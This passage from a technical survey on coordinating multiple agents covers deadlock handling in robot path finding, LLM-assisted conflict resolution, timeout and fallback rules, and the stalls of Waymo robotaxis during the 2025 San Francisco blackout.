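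The proof doesn't guarantee that all robots will be at their goals at the same time. A robot that has arrived has a low priority, so others can push it away, and Okumura and colleagues observed livelocks of this kind. This hardly matters for robots that deliver one package after another. When all robots must be at their goals together, the researchers used PIBT to bring them close and then switched to another solver. On one crowded map, this cut the number of failed runs from 674 to 102.

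A single doorway between two rooms doesn't meet the condition, because no loop passes through it. PIBT may still work there, since the robot with the higher priority can push the other back into its room. But if the other robot is in a dead end, it will refuse at every step and the first will keep asking. PIBT can't detect this request loop and relies on a step limit to end it.

Robots that have to turn before they can drive cause another problem, because a robot's acceptance of a request no longer means that its cell will be free. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that such a robot may still be in the cell at the next step because it has only begun to turn.

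### A language model that picks the strategy

*LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines PIBT with a language model that detects deadlocks. The system first simulates the next 16 steps of the robots' learned policy. It then gives the language model a log of the first four steps, with the positions and goals of the robots that didn't arrive during the simulation and of those near them.

The solver first marks a robot as stuck if it is standing still or wandering. It then groups stuck robots that are within two cells of each other, along with nearby robots that have already arrived, and picks one of two strategies for each group. Under "leader", the robot farthest from its goal goes first and the others give way. Under "radiation", which is for groups whose members are all close to their goals, all the robots move away from the centre of the group.

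The strategy sets the robots' priorities and preferred directions, and PIBT, rather than the language model, turns these into collision-free moves one step at a time. After 16 steps the system checks again, whether or not the jam has cleared. Because the strategy replaces PIBT's usual priorities, which rise as a robot waits, Okumura and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to it.

Seo and colleagues added this system to three learned policies. With 64 robots in a simulated warehouse, the success rate rose from 1% to 83% for one policy, from 14% to 74% for another and from 6% to 68% for the third. With four robots, all three policies already succeeded in at least 99% of runs without it.

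They also varied how long the system acts before it checks again, which is the closest available evidence on intervals that are too short or too long. With intervals of 8, 16 and 32 steps, the success rates were 70%, 74% and 75%, and the average run took 324, 325 and 339 steps. With 100 runs per setting, the differences in success could easily be due to chance. Longer interventions may waste some time, but the interval had little effect within this range.

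False alarms slow the robots down here too. With eight robots on a map from a video game, the average run took 98 steps without help from either model, 97 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 114 with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at telling stuck robots from those that are moving normally.

It is still unclear whether the job needs a language model. The prompt spells out the rules for grouping robots and choosing a strategy, and an ordinary program could apply them. Lengthening the log from four steps to eight did not help, so the researchers conclude that most of the jams were robots standing still, not wandering. A simple speed test would catch stationary robots, but the researchers did not compare the language model with one. A warehouse run of 512 steps can need up to 32 checks, and Seo and colleagues say the computation the models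 require is an obstacle to real-time use.

The 2025 thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* found that learned policies beat fixed rules in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots trained together and then acted separately. In simpler layouts, or where robots had enough room to move, fixed rules remained competitive because they need less computing.

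## Deciding alone when a request for coordination fails

Some requests never get a useful answer, no matter how many times an agent retries. A fallback that depends on nobody else always ends the wait, while retries and cooldowns may not. But an agent that decides alone may make a worse choice than the group would have, or one that conflicts with another agent's.

### Two robots that want the same goal

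*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives an example with two robots and two goals, G and H. One robot must go to G and the other to H. Robot 1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from H. Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G, and the team finishes when the later robot arrives.

A simple fallback gives goal G to the robot with the lowest number. Robot 1 then reaches G in 3 steps, but robot 2 needs 8 to reach H, so the team takes 8 steps. If robot 2 went to G and robot 1 to H, the team would take only 5. The fallback is three steps slower because it ignores how far the other robot then has to go.

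The study tested whether copies of a language model could find the better assignment without discussing it. Each robot ranks the goals and shares its ranking with the others once. When several robots want the same goal, each robot's copy of the model receives the same distances and names the robot that should have it. If all the copies name the same robot, the others go for their next choices. Otherwise the robots wait one step and try again, with the candidates listed in reverse order. If they still disagree, they wait another step and a random draw decides.

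Copies of one model are well suited to this question because, unlike at the dining table, they have to give the same answer.

Sinishaw and colleagues generated 100 maps with two to six robots each and ran seven small open-weight models five times on every map. They repeated each run with the same initial rankings but settled conflicts by the lowest-number rule.

| Model | Conflicts agreed at first attempt | Conflicts settled by random draw | Average steps, lowest number wins | Average steps, models decide |
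|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignments averaged 13.17 steps. The lowest-number rule came fairly close to this when the initial rankings were good, and it never needed a second attempt. Across all the models, teams using the rule finished in the shortest possible time in 48% of runs, compared with 55% when the models decided. With the rule, 37 of 3,500 runs were unfinished after 100 steps, compared with 9 when the models decided.

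Two copies can agree on a poor choice. In the example, if both name robot 1, they agree on the slower assignment. The initial rankings also matter. Qwen's copies agreed on nearly every conflict, but their rankings produced 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as either Gemma model's.

An ordinary program could probably do better than both methods. Every robot had the same distances, so each could calculate the team's finishing time for every possible winner and pick the one with the shortest time, with ties going to the lowest-numbered robot. The robots would then always agree, and in the example they would choose the five-step assignment. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test this approach, which depends on all the robots having the same information. In the study they did, because each robot was shown the whole map.

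The simulator makes one random draw for all the robots. Two real robots that each made their own draw would pick different winners half the time, so they would need a shared random number, or the lowest-number rule as a last resort.

### How long to wait before falling back

In the example, a coordinator's plan could save the robots at most three steps. If they stand still for more than three steps waiting for it, they lose more time than the plan could save. This suggests that an agent should fall back once it has waited L seconds, where L is the total loss from falling back, including both extra time and lower quality, measured in seconds of waiting.

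The total cost is then at most twice the best possible in hindsight:

1. Suppose the reply would arrive after T seconds, where T is infinite if it would never arrive.
2. An agent that knew T would either wait, at a cost of T, or fall back at once, at a cost of L, so the best possible cost is the smaller of the two.
3. If T is at most L, the rule waits for the reply and pays T, which is the best possible cost.
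4. If T is greater than L, the rule pays L for waiting and L for falling back, a total of 2L, when the best possible cost is L.

In the ski rental problem, a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting and buying skis. The solution is to rent until the total rent equals the price of a pair, and then buy.

Suppose agent A needs 25 seconds to load a local copy of the database and will later need 15 seconds to repeat some tests on the real one. L is then 40 seconds.

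| The reply would arrive after | Fall back at once | Wait however long it takes | Wait 40 seconds, then fall back | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 seconds | 40 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 45 seconds | 40 | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 600 | 80 | 40 |
| Never | 40 | No limit | 80 | 40 |

No other fixed limit gives a better guarantee. With a limit of 20 seconds, the cost is 60 if the reply was due at second 21, almost three times the 21 that was possible. With a limit of 80 seconds, the cost is 120 if the reply never comes, when 40 was possible. An agent that estimates L at half or double its true value therefore weakens its guarantee from twice the best possible cost to three times.

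Choosing the waiting limit at random gives a better guarantee on average. If the agent draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and waits L × ln(1 + 1.718u) seconds, its average loss is at most about 1.58 times the best possible. For L = 40, a draw of 0.5 gives a limit of about 25 seconds. Agents that draw separately also give up at different moments, which matters when many are waiting for the same reply.

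The rule rests on several assumptions:

- Every second of waiting costs the same. This fails for a car blocking a junction, because the queue behind it keeps growing.
- The agent knows L, and L doesn't change during the wait.
- The fallback always works.
- The agent does nothing useful while it waits. If A can load the local copy in the meantime, both the wait and the fallback cost less.

The limit also has to cover all attempts together. If A waits 40 seconds for each of three tries and then spends 40 seconds on its fallback, it takes 160 seconds in total, four times the shortest possible time. An agent that knows how long replies usually take can use those times to choose a better limit, as in the section on coding agents.

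### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the taxis sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these workers advise the cars but do not drive them.

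According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But requests for confirmation surged, and the backlog left some cars stopped in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. It explained that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to their depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the parking and recall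 of its cars. Over the day, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area.

A moderate increase in requests can cause such a sudden change. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all 70 are helping 800 cars, each answer takes 30 seconds, and every car asks at every dark light. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car drives for six minutes between dark lights, about 123 requests arrive each minute and the cars get prompt answers. If the blackout spreads and each car drives for only three minutes between dark lights, the assistants can't keep up. The queue grows until each car waits more than two minutes for an assistant, and it stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests.

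Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. The company says the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. There were 829 cars in the area, so many must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars.

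Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative withheld the number as a trade secret at a regulator's conference on 9 January. The company disclosed it three weeks later.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that one of them had waited on hold for 53 minutes. She objected that emergency workers had become roadside assistance for the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to phone Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take the cars off the road. Waymo's incident manager took full responsibility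 for the failures in communication.

Outside experts blamed Waymo's planning more than its cars. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote staff. Both experts wanted extra permit requirements for operators with fleets above a certain size.

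Waymo changed when its cars request help with dark traffic lights. More staff would shorten the queue, but the cars would still depend on getting an answer. Its filing describes a system for marking a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark lights as expected and make fewer requests. An alert now also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. Chinmay Jain, the company's product director, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

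A car that stands still until somebody answers is also making a decision, and a stopped car can be dangerous. The waiting rule can't determine how long the car should wait, because crossing alone carries a small chance of a serious crash, which is hard to express in seconds. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't separate crossings that a worker had confirmed from those the car decided on alone.

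Cars can also make wrong decisions on their own. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people were directing traffic. The recall did not concern the blackout system. But police were directing traffic at some junctions during the blackout, so a car that relies on the four-way-stop rule could meet an officer whose signals take precedence.

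### Asking only when necessary

Waymo reduced its requests after an overload. Other designs limit them from the start, either by asking a few agents first or by checking whether an agent needs to ask.

*CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) describes a method for repairing production plans after a disruption, such as the loss of a supplier. The affected agent first asks a small circle of others, chosen for their abilities, their closeness in the network and their similarity to agents it usually works with. Those that can help send offers, and the agent uses these to draft a new plan. It then checks that the plan meets the need, is not too risky and does not depart too far from the old one. If the draft passes, the agent confirms the offers. Otherwise, it widens the circle and asks again, until it reaches its limit on messages, time or widenings. A supplier that needs extra materials to keep its promise starts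 a circle of its own.

Bi compared this with a central planner that asks everyone. The planner's message count is 1 + 2V + C, where V is the number of agents it asks and C is the number of changes and additions to the plan. The simulated car cockpit supply network has 117 suppliers and customers. If V is 117, the planner needs 235 messages before it announces any changes or additions.

Suppose a CASCADE agent asks five others, gets three offers and finds that no plan built from them works. It then asks a circle of 15, gets six offers, and sends one award and one confirmation, for a total of 31 messages. If the repair sets off the same process at 11 more suppliers, the total reaches 372. A central planner that asks everyone would need only 283 messages if each of the 12 repairs makes four changes or additions to the plan. Bi likewise expects the method to help most when a disruption spreads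 beyond the nearest agents but not through the whole network.

In a simulated factory with 20 machines and six mobile robots, CASCADE needed fewer messages than the central planner and replanned much faster. Its risk check cut the average number of damaged products from 7.0 to 3.8 over five runs. In the supply network, Bi removed one supplier at a time in 84 cases. Both methods found a workable plan in 73 of them, and at least one method failed in the other 11. Bi does not report how much the two methods' plans differed in cost, so the loss in quality from asking fewer agents is unclear. Bi also did not compare CASCADE with a circle of fixed size, which might have worked as well.

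If no machine nearby can take over a job, the factory version passes the problem to a central controller or a human manager. This is a sensible last resort for a rare problem, but after a disruption that affects the whole factory, many agents could ask the same manager for help at once, as Waymo's cars did with its remote staff.

*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Exchange Protocol, designed for agents with different owners, who may not want to share everything they know. An agent first checks whether its own memory and skills are enough for a task. A language model makes this judgement, and if the model fails, the agent falls back on a simple test of how closely its stored material matches the task. If its memory and skills are enough, the agent answers alone. Otherwise, it lists what is missing and asks a few suitable peers for each item.

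Wang, Zhai and colleagues compared AEP with sending requests directly to known agents under the Agent2Agent protocol and with broadcasting each request to every known agent. The table shows the results with 64 agents. A language model scored the answers out of 100.

| Tasks | Direct requests | Broadcast | AEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 34 points, 4,700 tokens per task | 33 points, 26,200 tokens | 100 points, 19,200 tokens |
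| Daily services | 31 points, 4,200 tokens | 26 points, 23,300 tokens | 81 points, 18,000 tokens |
| Research | 25 points, 4,000 tokens | 33 points, 35,200 tokens | 99 points, 14,900 tokens |

AEP used fewer tokens than broadcasting and scored much higher, but it used about four times as many tokens as direct requests. Each run had only six tasks. The necessary knowledge was deliberately spread across agents, so an agent could seldom do well alone. The benchmark therefore shows that choosing the right peers helps, but it doesn't show how often the initial check avoids an unnecessary request or how often an agent wrongly concludes that it knows enough.

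In a test with 16 agents, the researchers removed the layer that contains this check and the list of missing items. The agents still completed every task, but their average score fell from 97 to 33. An agent that can always produce some answer will never stall, so counting completed tasks can miss bad decisions.

Deciding alone does the least harm when every agent can do the whole job. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (Nair and Saini, 2026) describes several computers that run the same language model. A computer that has recently processed a prompt can reuse part of that work for later prompts with the same beginning. Each computer therefore keeps an estimate of what the others have stored, and forwards a request to the one with the longest match. If that computer doesn't answer in time, the sender tries the next best, which may be itself. A mistaken timeout wastes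 time but can't cause a wrong answer, because any of the computers can run the request from scratch.

Nair and Saini simulated four computers with different network delays. Without forwarding, requests took 0.323 seconds on average. Forwarding cut the average to 0.310 seconds with a 2-millisecond delay but raised it to 0.785 seconds with a 200-millisecond delay. They used a very small model and short prompts, and a larger model would gain more from reusing work. But on a slow network, the computers in this test should have handled requests themselves.

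The paper gives no value for the timeout. Under the waiting rule, a computer that needs about 0.32 seconds to run a request itself should wait that long for another computer. If the other computer has crashed, the request takes about 0.65 seconds in total.

### When many agents fall back together

A fallback that is harmless when one agent uses it can cause trouble when many use it at once, as hundreds of Waymo cars can block a city by stopping at junctions. In a commentary on the blackout, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear the jam, because some cars have to move before others can. They need the wait-for graph so that they can answer the cars at the front first.

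Agents that lose the same coordinator are likely to time out together. Suppose 50 agents ask a scheduler which of ten servers to use, and the scheduler crashes. After 30 seconds, all 50 give up and choose the server that was least busy on the last list they received, so that server gets all 50 jobs. If each agent chose at random, the busiest server would typically get eight or nine jobs. If the agents were numbered from 0 to 49 and each used the server matching the last digit of its number, every server would get exactly five. This works because the agents agreed on the rule before they lost contact.

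The same crowding occurred in Nair and Saini's network without any failure. Each of the four computers chose for itself, but all of them used the same rule and similar information. The busiest one handled 65% to 76% of the requests, and 88% when a few topics dominated, compared with 29% to 35% without forwarding. Its share fell to 42% when the computers updated each other only every five minutes, because outdated information made their choices differ. The tests sent one request at a time, so the busiest computer never had a queue, and the measured speeds don't include delays from crowding.

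To limit crowding, Nair and Saini propose that an overloaded computer announce its long queue and that the others stop forwarding requests to it for a set time. But if they all stopped and resumed together, the queue could return. Adding a random amount of time to each computer's pause would prevent this.

A fallback can also conflict with the plan it replaces if only some of the agents receive that plan. Suppose a coordinator tells two robots that robot 2 should take G, but robot 1 never gets the message. Robot 1 times out, applies the lowest-number rule and also heads for G. The robots can reduce this risk by acting on a plan only after every robot has confirmed it. The last confirmation can get lost too, so they still need to be able to notice each other and resolve the conflict when they meet, for example by planning jointly as a small group.

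### Replies that arrive after the fallback

After a timeout, the other agent may still be working on the request. Suppose agent A asks agent B to order ten sensors, waits 30 seconds and then orders them itself. If B was only slow and places its own order three seconds later, twenty sensors arrive.

A can send a cancellation when it gives up. If the cancellation reaches B before second 33, B drops the job. If it arrives later, B has to report that it has already placed the order, and A must then cancel one of the two orders. A could wait for B to confirm the cancellation before ordering, but B may not answer that request either.

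A deadline in the original request helps more, because B can obey it without hearing from A again. If A tells B not to order after second 30, and waits until second 32 to order itself in case their clocks differ slightly, B won't order after A does. But the deadline can't prevent a duplicate if B ordered at second 29 and its reply got lost.

Duplicate-safe actions can prevent two agents from making the same purchase twice. A gives the purchase one order number, which both agents use, and the shop ignores a second order with the same number. The first section describes this fix for repeated requests from one sender, and here it applies to two. It works only if both orders go to the same shop. If A's fallback is to buy from a different one, A should check the original shop's records before it buys, or choose an order that it can return.

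A late reply can also grant a resource the agent no longer needs. If B grants A the database at second 45, after A has started using its local copy, A must release it. If A ignores the message, the database stays locked and other agents may wait for it indefinitely. Making the grant a lease, which expires after a set time, prevents this.

Replies should also name the request they answer. A remote worker's permission to cross is valid for one junction at one moment. If it arrives after the car has crossed without it, the car must not apply it to the next junction.

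In Nair and Saini's network, a late reply means only that two computers have done the same work. The method they describe includes no cancellation, so a slow computer may finish a request that the sender has already run itself. This wastes only a fraction of a second of computing when the network is lightly loaded, but when many requests time out because the computers are overloaded, the duplicated work adds to the overload, just as retries do.
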